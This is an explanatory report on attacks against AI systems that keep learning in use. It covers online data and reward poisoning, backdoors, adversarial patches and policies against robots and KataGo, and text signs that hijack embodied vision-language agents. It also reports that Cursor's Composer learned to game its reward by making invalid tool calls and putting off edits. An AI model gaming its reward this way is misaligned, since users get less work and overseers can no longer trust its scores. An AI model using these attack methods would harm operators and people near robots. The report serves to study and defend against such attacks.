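# Attacks on AI systems while they act and learn in the physical world

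## What does it mean for an AI system to learn while in use?

A machine-learning model uses a long list of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. For most systems, training ends before release, but some keep learning while in use. A coding assistant can learn from what programmers keep and delete, a factory camera can adapt to a new production line, and a robot can train on recordings of its own work. Anyone who can influence what such a system encounters in use, including an attacker, can influence how it changes.

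### Frozen models and models that keep changing

Developers usually train an AI system, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. Deployment is the period in which a system is in real use, whether or not it is still learning. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) compares two forms of an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. The frozen CodeBot learns from code up to a cutoff date, and users then work for months with the same weights that evaluators tested. Its developers may collect feedback in that time, but they use it to build a new version, which gets its own tests. The other CodeBot changes its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion, so by month six they are using a model that nobody has evaluated.

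A chatbot that recalls a user's name is usually looking up a stored note, without changing its weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative excludes such memory from "continual learning", partly because errors in it are much easier to fix. An operator can delete a bad note, but nobody has a reliable way to remove one bad lesson from a network's weights. The distinction is less useful for security, since a planted note also changes how the system behaves later. The term "learner state" covers both notes and weights, because it means everything the learner carries from one step to the next, whether weights, value estimates, counts or stored experience.

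Most large language models are still frozen while in use, and the Initiative judged in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models. But some products already learned from use. In September 2025, the code-editor company Cursor was retraining its autocomplete on users' reactions several times a day. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstated things a little in March 2026 when it described experience from deployment as "entirely unexploited" under the prevailing way of training. The customer-support system in *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) feeds the judgements of support staff back into a language model, which cut its retraining cycle from months to weeks. Trajectory, a start-up that sells this kind of learning to other firms, updates models weekly and aims to do so hourly or after every interaction, according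 to MediaPost. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) proposes continual learning as a service for language-model agents. In factories, a feature from the software firm MVTec adapts image recognition to changing production environments, as Automation World reported in *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026).

### The loop, step by step

Cursor's autocomplete, called Tab, is a good first case because each turn of the loop is so small. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, sets out how it works:

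1. Observe. A programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and the model receives the current state of the code.
2. Act. The model shows a suggestion, or shows nothing.
3. Receive feedback. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key, or doesn't.
4. Update. Training software turns the reaction into a number and adjusts the weights.
5. Act again, this time with the new weights.

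Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and collect the data for the next one. The fifth step makes this process a loop. Users' next reactions are to the changed model, so an error that gets into the weights also affects which data come in afterwards. If the model stops making some kind of suggestion, users can no longer accept it, and Cursor stops getting evidence that it was a good suggestion.

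### Four terms

In online learning, data arrive one item or batch at a time and the model changes as they arrive. A simple example is a machine that measures parts on a conveyor belt and keeps a running average of their width, m. When part number n arrives with width x, the machine replaces m by m + (x − m)/n. The learner's whole state is two numbers, m and n. After 99 parts averaging 10 mm, one false reading of 20 mm moves the mean to 10.1 mm. But this mean adapts very slowly if the parts really do change, so an engineer might use a fixed step instead, replacing m by m + 0.1(x − m), to follow recent data. The same false reading would then move the estimate to 11 mm, because a learner that adapts faster gives each new input more influence, including false ones.

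Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a score. The state is the situation the agent is in (for Tab, the code on the screen), the action is what it does there, and the reward is the number it gets for doing so. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Jain gives a worked example of how reward shapes policy. Suppose the designers want Tab to make a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

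0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is above zero exactly when p is above 25%. Nobody has to program the threshold into the model. It comes out of the feedback. (The reward in the actual product is more complicated, and takes in the size of the suggestion and possible jumps to other places in the code.)

The update itself uses a result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a|s, θ) · R(s, a)]

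Here θ stands for the weights, J for the average reward, π(a|s, θ) for the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and R for the reward. The first factor inside the brackets is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. The reward multiplies this factor, so a positive reward makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The formula has no term for whether the reward is genuine, so if somebody flips the reward's sign, the weights move in the opposite direction.

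An agent also needs to explore by sometimes trying actions whose value it doesn't yet know. This is easier in a simulator. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the firm that supplied infrastructure for Cursor's training, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a simulated task can be attempted 16 or 128 times from the same starting point, whereas a live user provides only one attempt, and a strange one affects a real customer. Federico Cassano, a research lead at Cursor, adds that the model must already be good before live learning can start, because otherwise people won't use it and there will be no feedback.

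Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific set of data, as when a company trains a general speech recogniser on recordings from one call centre. Cursor's Composer 2 is an unusually large example. Cursor took Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had released, and trained it further on code and then by reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. Only about a quarter of the computing effort went into the original model, a Cursor executive said in The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Fine-tuning mostly happens before release, but when developers repeat it on data from deployment, the system slowly learns from its use.

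Test-time adaptation means updating a model during use, based only on the unlabelled inputs it receives, without rewards or user feedback. For example, if a car's camera model was trained on clear days and the car drives into fog, the model might re-estimate the average brightness and contrast of the incoming pictures and rescale them to match its training data.

### Cursor's real-time reinforcement learning

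In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor had extended the method from autocomplete to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. They use live data because, in their view, a simulator can reproduce a programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer.

A cycle begins with software in the editor recording what users do after each response. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) from sessions with the current checkpoint and turns users' reactions into rewards. Cassano describes this as looking for signals that the user was "happy or sad" about what the model produced. The training system then calculates an adjustment to all the weights. Engineers run the new checkpoint through a set of evaluations, including the company's own CursorBench,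 and release it if they find no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours. Composer differs from the ever-changing CodeBot in that each checkpoint stays fixed while it serves users, and the next must pass a test before replacing it.

Speed matters because the policy gradient formula holds only for actions that came from the policy being adjusted, so reactions to an older model are less useful. Cursor tries to keep its data fully or almost fully "on-policy", meaning that the model being trained is the one that produced the data. According to AI Engineer, Trajectory is working on how to learn from sessions that reach training after the model has changed. If that works well, old logs will stay useful for longer, presumably to attackers as well.

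Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test on Composer 1.5, in which some users got the new version and others the old. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. They give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures also seem closely related to the reactions that the model trains on, so they are better evidence that training shifts the model's behaviour towards what the feedback favours than that the code improved.

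The same loop changed Composer's behaviour in two ways that Cursor did not want. Both are examples of reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward rather than doing the task.

The first flaw concerned tool calls, the requests by which Composer reads a file or runs a command. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Under the formula, each update made failed attempts rarer because they earned a negative reward. Attempts with an invalid call were left out of the updates, so no negative reward reduced their probability. Their share could then grow, since the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

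The other flaw was harder to see. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write, so it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of editing would have dropped steeply without intervention. Engineers noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

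Both cases were the company's own mistakes rather than attacks on Composer, and engineers found and repaired them. They still show, in a commercial product, that an error in the path from user to reward changes what the model does. The update rule processes a planted error the same way as an accidental one.

Jackson and colleagues are fairly unconcerned about reward hacking. They argue that a model that cheats in a simulator just gets a higher score, while real users complain, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. If the reward captures what users want, then raising it yields a better model by definition, but the argument depends heavily on that condition. It also assumes that the people giving feedback are honest customers, which an attacker would try to make false. They do have a point about simulators, since Cursor later blamed synthetic training tasks for more reward hacking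 in Composer 2.5, as The Indian Express reported.

### Where an outsider could get in

The loop has six places where somebody other than the operator might have an influence.

| Point of entry | What passes through it | How an outsider might have influence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Images, sound, distance readings | Interfering with the signal that a device receives |
| Surroundings | The objects, people and text that the system observes | Changing something in the scene, or in a file that an agent reads |
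| Reward or feedback | Key presses, ratings, complaints, scores | Using the product, perhaps from many accounts |
| Logs | Records of past sessions that await training | Taking part in sessions, or breaking into the storage |
| Stored experience | Episodes, notes or recordings that the learner uses again | Getting a misleading episode saved |
| Update channel | New weights on their way to the running system | Breaking into the network or a supplier |

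Sensors and surroundings are easy to confuse as sources of error. When a camera films a misleading sign, the camera is working correctly and the problem is the sign. Stored experience differs from ordinary logs because the system may learn from the same item many times, so one bad episode can affect it more than once. A robot that trains on its own recordings is the clearest physical example. For chatbots, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are the obvious way to attack through feedback.

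How many people can reach a given point depends on product settings. Under Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on the prompts, code and editor actions of users who have turned "Privacy Mode" off, but not on those of users who have it on. The path through logs can be much slower. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, consumers who switch off model training keep their new chats out of future training, but their earlier data stay in models that have already been trained, so any effect a bad record had on those models would also remain.

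Securing the update channel is an ordinary computer security problem, though frequent learning means that updates are sent through it often. For Composer 2, Dzhulgakov describes sending updates for a one-terabyte model to computing clusters around the world, usually in under a minute. Cassano says that real-time reinforcement learning uses the same technology, and neither mentions tampering.

### What attackers want and what they know

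An attacker may want to degrade the system, for example by making a coding assistant so unreliable that people switch it off. A more ambitious attacker may steer the agent towards a target policy, which is the behaviour the attacker wants it to learn, such as recommending one supplier's software or, for a delivery robot, avoiding a certain street. Or the attacker may plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

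In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) divide attacks on predictive systems a little differently, into attacks on availability, integrity and privacy. Availability attacks degrade a system until it is useless, integrity attacks include steering and backdoors, and privacy attacks extract information without necessarily changing what the system does. They point out that a backdoor's trigger must be rare in normal operation, or users will set it off by accident and get suspicious. The attacker also has to influence both the training data, to plant the backdoor, and a later input, to set it off. In a system that learns from its inputs, the same access might be enough for both.

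Some of these aims are easier to hide than others. An evaluation like Cursor's is meant to catch a general loss of quality, but a backdoor can pass it if none of the test cases contains the trigger.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's inner workings. Under the strict definition of Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker also knows the training data and settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the system's behaviour, as any customer does. Many cases fall in between and are called gray-box. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but researchers use them to find out how bad the worst case is.

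Learning in use complicates this, because knowledge of the weights goes out of date. A copy of Composer's weights from the morning may describe a model that no user has by the evening. Black-box attackers lose less, since they can watch whichever version is running and choose their next move by what it does. An attack whose next move depends on the learner's current state is an adaptive attack. (Vassilev and colleagues use "adaptive" for something else, an attacker who knows which defences are in place.)

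## How do these attacks differ from poisoning the training data beforehand?

Researchers classify attacks by timing, as well as by the attacker's goal and knowledge. An attacker either corrupts the training data before developers release a model or manipulates the model's inputs afterwards. This division doesn't apply to a system that learns in use, because it trains and operates at the same time. Some common assumptions about attackers and defences don't apply either.

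### Where the NIST taxonomy puts online learning

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025, divides attacks into two stages, training and deployment. In the training stage, an attacker who controls some of the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the training code can mount a poisoning attack. In the deployment stage, the model "is already trained", which leaves evasion (changing an input so that the model errs on it) and attacks on privacy or availability. The taxonomy makes a similar division for chatbots and other generative models. Their training stage includes initial training on huge collections of data and later fine-tuning, while most attacks on the deployed model work through prompts, which the attacker types in or hides in documents that the model reads.

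Cursor's autocomplete fits neither stage of the taxonomy because it keeps learning from programmers' reactions after deployment. Someone who uses many accounts to reject good suggestions isn't poisoning the data beforehand, since the model is already deployed, and isn't carrying out an evasion attack, since the model's weights change. The taxonomy also treats control over training data, control over a finished model's inputs and permission to query the model as separate capabilities, but an ordinary editing session could give a user some of each.

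Vassilev and colleagues discuss online learning briefly. Their real-world examples of poisoning are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In all three cases, the attackers acted after the system was released and relied on its continual updates. Their taxonomy attributes the risk to online learning but still classifies these attacks as poisoning, which it defines as an attack during the training stage.

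The glossary defines the training stage as the one in which a model learns its parameters from data, and the deployment stage as the one in which the model is in live use. A system can be in both stages at once under these definitions, so the taxonomy can include online learners. But some of its advice depends on the model having stopped learning, such as cleaning the data before training and inspecting the model before deployment. There is no time for these steps if a system updates after every input, and little time if it updates every few hours.

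### Three kinds of attack compared

| | Training-time poisoning | Evasion | Online attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the attacker act? | Before deployment | During use | During use |
| What can the attacker see? | At best, the whole training set | The current input and at best the model, which stays the same | Past and current inputs and at best the model as it is now, but no future inputs |
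| Can the attacker correct course? | Rarely, once training is over | Yes, by trying again on the same model | Yes, but the model keeps changing and past inputs are out of reach |
| Does order matter? | Little, if developers shuffle the data | Not for separate inputs, though timing can matter against an agent | Usually |
| Does the effect last? | Until developers retrain or replace the model | The model itself doesn't change | Until later data overwrite it or the operator restores an older state |
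| Who can inspect the data first? | Whoever assembles the training set, with time to spare | An automatic filter, at the moment of use | The same kind of filter, plus engineers if there is a pause before the update |

According to *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2020), an attacker who poisons a fixed data set can study all of it and decide once. An online attacker has to decide at every step without knowing what comes next, and can't go back to alter earlier data. The paper also describes an intermediate case, the "clairvoyant" attacker, who acts step by step but knows every future input.

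In their simulation, an attacker who didn't know the future data did almost as well as one who did. The victim sorted a stream of 500 numbers into two clusters, and the attacker's penalty combined the size of the changes to the data with the victim's distance from the attacker's goal. The attacker who knew the future data had a penalty of 1,256, while one who planned ahead using only the data so far had a penalty of 1,265. Leaving the data alone would have given a penalty of 3,643. This was an easy test for the attacker, though, since the numbers came from a source that never changed and the attacker knew the victim's exact state and update rule.

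### A worked example

Take the fixed-step learner from the conveyor-belt example, which replaces its estimate m by m + 0.1(x − m) for each input x, and start it at 0. Honest inputs are all 0. An attacker manages to send seven inputs of 2, and after k of them the estimate is

m = 2(1 − 0.9ᵏ),

which is about 1.04 for k = 7. Seven honest zeros then multiply it by 0.9 each time and bring it back to about 0.50.

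If the attacker instead adds the same seven values to a batch of 1,000 zeros before training, and the learner computes the mean once, the result is 14/1,007, or about 0.014. At its peak, the online attack caused about 75 times as much error with the same false data. But that error fades, and after 41 honest inputs it is smaller than the batch learner's, which stays at 0.014 for as long as its developers keep the model.

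The order of the inputs also affects the online learner. If the seven zeros come before the seven 2s, its estimate ends at 1.04 instead of 0.50, while the plain mean of the fourteen numbers is 1 in either order. An attacker who can see the estimate can also change tactics, for instance by holding it at 1.04 with inputs of 1.04, which are less conspicuous than 2s.

The example also shows why it is hard to inspect a stream. The seventh false input raises the estimate by 0.106, and the first honest one afterwards lowers it by 0.104, so an operator who watches only the size of each update can't tell the false input from the honest one. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe the same problem for models that learn one data set after another, where both attacker and defender can see only the current data set. For a family of learners that penalise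 each update for moving the model too far, they prove that in some problems no choice of penalty guarantees convergence if the attacker can shift the data in a fixed share of all rounds. A malicious shift then looks statistically the same as a real change in the world. This is a worst-case result for one family of methods, so it doesn't show that every live learner is indefensible. Still, most standard defences against poisoning don't suit continual learning, according to *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025).

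### Online learning is not always easier to attack

Much of the damage in the example comes from the fixed step of 0.1. The running mean uses a step of 1/n for the nth input, so seven 2s that arrive after 1,000 zeros move the estimate only to 0.014, as in the batch. If the 2s had come first, the estimate would have started at 2 and still been 0.14 after 100 inputs. This early error matters if people rely on the system from the first day.

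A step that shrinks even faster protects the learner from bad data that arrives late but gives the earliest data a lasting influence. With a step of 0.25/n, seven 2s after 1,000 zeros move the estimate by only about 0.0035, while seven 2s at the start leave it at about 0.30 even after 1,000 clean zeros.

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, found the same pattern in simple classifiers that learned from streams of 400 examples. The learner was more vulnerable with their fastest-shrinking step size (0.25/n on three of the four data sets) than with a constant or slowly shrinking one, and the attacks concentrated on the start of the stream. With the other two schedules, an attacker who cared only about the final classifier did best by altering examples near the end. Their attacker knew the whole stream in advance and could alter any position in it. A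 real attacker who arrives a year after a product's launch can't alter the early examples, so a shrinking step size does give an established product some protection.

Attacking a fixed data set has advantages as well. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on a stored batch of rewards as "relatively easier" than attacks on a live agent, because all the data are available at once. But the batch can be hard to reach. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to mount in the real world because it requires control over the training process. A product that learns from its users gives every user a little of that control. Access is therefore the more dependable advantage of attacking a live learner, since the effect of each false input depends on the update rule.

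Bad data can also damage a live learner in ways that don't show up until later. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, studied image classifiers that learn new classes in successive rounds, and asked whether bad data in one round could stop the model from learning properly in the next. In one of their six attacks, the model sees handwritten 2s labeled "9" before any real 9s have arrived, so it later has to fit two different shapes to one label. They report strong vulnerability across more than 4,480 simulations, with three learning methods and two small image collections. Such an attack is hard to notice when it happens, because it can damage a class the operator has no test data for yet. But the attacker needs to know something about what the model will learn next, which is easier to guess for digits than for most products.

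### What changes when the learner acts

The estimate in the worked example recovered because uncorrupted inputs kept arriving regardless of its value. A reinforcement learner is not guaranteed such inputs, because its own behaviour determines which data it sees next.

Suppose m is a delivery robot's estimate of the delay in corridor A, in minutes. The true delay is 0, and the delay in corridor B is always 0.6 minutes. After four false readings of 2, m is 0.69, so the robot switches to B. The attacker can now stop, because the robot gets no readings from A while it uses B, and m stays at 0.69. Two accurate readings would lower m to 0.56 and bring the robot back to A, but if the robot tries A at random on one trip in twenty, collecting them takes 40 trips on average.

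If the attacker had instead made a slow corridor look fast, the robot would have gone there, met the real delay and corrected itself, unless the attacker kept interfering. This is one reason it helps the attacker to watch the agent's current state, and Zhang and colleagues prove that attacks on rewards can be much faster when the attacker does so.

### What the physical world adds

Physical surroundings make precise attacks harder. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an altered object meant to fool a camera must work at different distances and angles, in different light and through an imperfect lens. An attacker who wants a reading of 2 may get 1.3 or 2.4. Such errors can ruin an attack that depends on exact values, but an attack that only needs to shift readings in one direction still works, because the errors roughly cancel out over many inputs.

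Noise also helps hide an attack. If honest readings scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate in the worked example varies by about 0.23 even without an attack. One false reading of 2 moves it by 0.2, which would be hard to distinguish from this normal variation.

Attackers have more limited access to a physical system than to a website. Somebody who wants to mislead a warehouse robot may have to be in the warehouse, and may be able to get in only during one shift. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) gives a simple model of this kind of limit. Its "fully-online" attacker can insert examples only at positions fixed in advance, and knows the data stream only up to the present.

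The other difference is that some actions can't be undone. An operator can reset m to 0 from a backup in a second, but that won't repair a machine that the robot has driven into. Evasion can also cause an irreversible collision, even though it leaves the model intact. In an online attack, however, the first sign of corrupted learning may be the harmful action itself, whereas a developer who accidentally poisons a model in a simulator can throw it away.

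### What to call them

Many papers call attacks on a live learner "training-time" attacks. In their work on rewards, Zhang and colleagues use the term for interference with an agent that learns as it acts, and use "test-time" for attacks on a fixed policy. They reason that an attacker can change the policy itself when the agent is "ever-learning". Hu and Duan similarly assume a "training-phase" attacker who knows the continual learner's current state.

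This usage is consistent if "training" means a process that can happen at any time, but most of the NIST taxonomy encourages readers to think of training as a period that ends at release. Those readers could wrongly conclude that a live product is safe from such attacks. The term "test-time" is no clearer, because test-time adaptation is a form of learning.

Even "fully online" has two meanings. Wang and Chaudhuri use it to describe the attacker's goal of doing damage throughout the stream, and they assume the attacker knows the whole stream beforehand. In the 2019 work on defences, the attacker doesn't know what comes later in the stream. Both also use "semi-online" for cases where a stream trains a classifier and only the final version matters. If that version is deployed only after training, the attack ends before deployment, regardless of how the training algorithm works.

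An older pair of terms, which Kluss and Bunzel still use, avoids some of this confusion. A "causative" attacker can influence the training data and so the learning, while an "exploratory" attacker can manipulate only the test data. This distinction depends on what the attack changes, so it also applies to a system that keeps learning after deployment, but it doesn't separate attacks before deployment from attacks during it.

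Training-time poisoning changes the learner state before deployment, while an online attack changes it during use. Evasion misleads a system in use through an altered input, without changing the learner state.

### Borderline cases

Online attacks and training-time poisoning are most often hard to tell apart when a system is retrained periodically, as Cursor's Composer is. Within one cycle, an attack resembles training-time poisoning because the data sit in a batch, engineers can examine them, and their order may not matter. Between cycles, the attacker can try out the new checkpoint and respond to it. This is best called an online attack, since the product keeps learning while in use. But if developers collect feedback for a year and use it to train a separate successor, false feedback is training-time poisoning. No exact interval separates the two. A longer gap gives the operator more time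 to check the data, but it also gives the attacker more time to add to them.

Vassilev and colleagues give a physical example involving systems that detect cyberattacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant, because its normal signals drift over time. While the operators are collecting data, an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors. The detector learns to treat those signals as normal, so a later attack on the plant goes unnoticed. The taxonomy describes the false signals as arriving "at training time", although the plant is running and the detector may be monitoring it. If the detector is monitoring the plant, the false signals are an online attack, and the later attack exploits what the detector has learned.

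An attacker may plant a backdoor and trigger it months later. If the attacker plants it before release, the attack is training-time poisoning even though the trigger appears only in use, because the trigger activates behaviour that the model already has. If the attacker plants it through interactions with a deployed learner, it is an online attack. Continued learning can also gradually erase a backdoor. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model by sending updates to a server, and Vassilev and colleagues note that most backdoors there disappear if the attacker's devices stop taking part regularly. However, some backdoors in other models survive fine-tuning.

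Attacks on stored documents are harder to classify. The taxonomy classifies poisoning a chatbot's reference library as prompt injection, a deployment-time attack, because the model's weights stay the same. That is reasonable if a person chose the documents and the system only looks things up in them, since there is no learning to attack. But if an agent saves material from its own sessions and consults it later, those files are part of its learner state, and planting one is an online attack.

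## How can a system be misled while it acts, without changing what it has learned?

In an evasion attack, an attacker can mislead a system by altering what it observes, acting as another agent in its surroundings, or placing objects or text in the scene. Evasion works whether or not the system is still learning, so it is a baseline for judging attacks on the learning itself.

Nearly all of this research assumes a fixed policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Policies* that this assumption is realistic for safety-critical systems, because retraining after validation could introduce new faults.

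### Altered observations

A robot's mistakes carry over from one step to the next, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photo has no effect on the next photo. At each step t, the robot's policy f turns an observation xₜ and an instruction l into an action, aₜ = f(xₜ, l). The action then helps determine the next state, sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ), where T stands for the physics of the surroundings. An attacker who alters one observation therefore also changes where the robot will be when it makes its next observation.

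How far the errors build up depends on how well the policy corrects itself. Suppose an altered picture pushes a gripper 1 mm further off course at every step, while the policy's reaction multiplies the error by c. An error of d millimetres then becomes c·d + 1. If c is 0.5, the gripper never strays more than 2 mm. If c is 1, the policy doesn't correct itself at all, and the gripper is 100 mm off after 100 steps. If c is 1.05, it is 2.6 metres off after the same number of steps. c can exceed 1 when a policy has learned from recordings of successful work, because they contain few examples of being badly off course, so the policy's actions can get worse the further it strays.

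The effect of an error also depends on when it occurs. An error of 2 mm is harmless while an arm crosses open space but may make the task fail when the gripper is closing on a small handle. An attacker who can interfere only briefly does best to act at such a moment, or early enough for the error to grow.

In 2017, Huang and colleagues, Kos and Song, and Lin and colleagues published the first attacks of this kind on deep reinforcement learning. They showed that small changes to the images an agent receives could mislead its policy. As Gleave and colleagues point out, this work assumed that the attacker could edit the images directly. A pedestrian can change what a car's camera records, but can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

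More recent work uses changes that someone could make with a printer. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) attacked models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Their attacker watches only the first few frames of a task, then computes a single patterned patch that stays in view for the rest of it. The patch draws the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and changes the arm's path. In long simulated tasks, the predicted direction of movement usually changed by 30 to 60 degrees in the first frame with the patch.

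After watching 30 frames, the attacker made OpenVLA, an openly released model, fail 73.8% of attempts at a group of short tasks and 86.6% at a group of long ones. Wang, Han and colleagues explain that short, tightly constrained movements let the robot correct small deviations before they matter. This fits the idea that errors compound, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A third group of tasks, not much longer than the short ones, had the highest failure rate of all, at 90.7%. Some of the failures on long tasks may also have nothing to do with the patch. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, found that OpenVLA failed 46.3% of the long tasks and 15.3% of the short ones with no patch in view. (The two teams may count failures differently, since Wang, Han and colleagues report an older attack that left only 12% of long tasks failed.)

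The same experiments show that an attacker who watches for longer can design a better patch but has less of the task left to disrupt. When the attacker watched 40 frames instead of 30, the failure rate rose slightly on the long tasks, to 89.1%, and fell slightly on the short ones, to 72.4%.

### Another agent's behaviour

An attacker who can't tamper with a system's camera may still be able to walk in front of it. Gleave and colleagues tested this in simulated contests between two robots, an attacker and a victim. They froze the victim's policy, which made the victim part of the attacker's surroundings, and trained the attacker to beat it with ordinary reinforcement learning. The attacker could see the victim's actions but not its weights.

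In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of games. An adversarial blocker won 86%, although it never stood up. It fell to the ground in contorted positions, and the runner then fell over without being touched. Training the adversarial blocker took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the runner.

To check that the runner was reacting to what it saw, Gleave and colleagues replaced its view of the opponent with a fixed, typical position. The blinded runner did worse against a normal blocker, which now won 78% of games, but it beat the adversary in 99% of games. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so strange behaviour alone wasn't enough to cause the failures. The adversary had found particular postures that the runner's policy responded to badly.

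The method had mixed results in simulated sumo, where a robot that falls over loses at once, so the adversary had to stay upright. It knelt in the middle of the ring and easily beat one victim, but did worse than ordinary opponents against two others. The adversary did worse still when both robots had simpler, four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary with fewer joints has fewer ways to show its victim something confusing.

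These victims were fairly weak players in an artificial world, and a much better policy might resist such attacks. Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture stones, is a good test of this. KataGo, an openly available Go program, is far stronger than any human, and its opponent can only make legal moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries that could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights.

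The researchers' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule against premature passing and trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Looking ahead helped KataGo but didn't solve the problem, since the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

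The adversary plays so poorly that most amateurs can beat it. It wins only by exploiting a particular blind spot in its target. Human experts have learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs, so the attack doesn't require a computer once somebody has found it.

*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an attack in a setting that is not a contest. A simulated robot has to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated person moves about on the other side of a road that neither can cross. The person can affect the robot only by being seen. In one episode, the person loitered near a corner, and the robot froze on its way to the second box and stayed frozen until time ran out. The simulation was very simple, but the situation is closer to a warehouse than Go is.

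### Attempts at defence

The obvious defence is to train the victim against the attack. When Gleave and colleagues did this, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But the retrained runner became worse at playing against normal blockers, though mixing some of them into the training limited the damage. When the researchers ran their attack again on the retrained runners, they found new adversaries that won at least as often as the first, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Tripping is a more ordinary way to win, which Gleave and colleagues took as a sign that repeated training might eventually help.

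KataGo has had much more of this training. Since December 2022, its developer has started a small share of its practice games from positions like those in the ring attack, and KataGo learned to defend well against the original adversary. For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new adversaries against later versions. One got the December 2023 version to give away two stones, and won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Another used a larger ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

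Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo could beat the adversaries from all previous rounds, but it still lost 42% of games to the last adversary when it examined 65,536 positions per move. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program, won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Replacing KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, didn't remove the weakness either.

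The defences did make attacks require more computation and, at high levels of search, succeed less reliably. But KataGo seems to have learned particular examples of the ring rather than the general idea, which a human beginner can pick up from a short explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect this is because KataGo practises against copies of itself, which never explore the positions where both are weak. Most robots operate in a far less orderly world than a Go board, so they are probably no easier to protect.

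### Signs that a machine reads as orders

Some newer robots and vehicles make high-level decisions using a large vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. A drone's software might send the model a picture of two roofs, ask which is safer to land on, and fly the drone to the one it names. The model can also read words in the picture, and it doesn't reliably distinguish them from its operator's instructions. Attackers have long exploited the same weakness in chatbots through prompt injection. UC Santa Cruz (2026), where much of the research on signs took place, describes such attacks as purely digital until now.

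*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", tested signs in three simulated applications and on a small robotic car. The attacker can't touch the vehicle or its software but can put a sign where the camera will see it. The attack is black-box, but it assumes that the attacker knows the task and the operator's written instructions to the model, and can try out signs on the same model beforehand.

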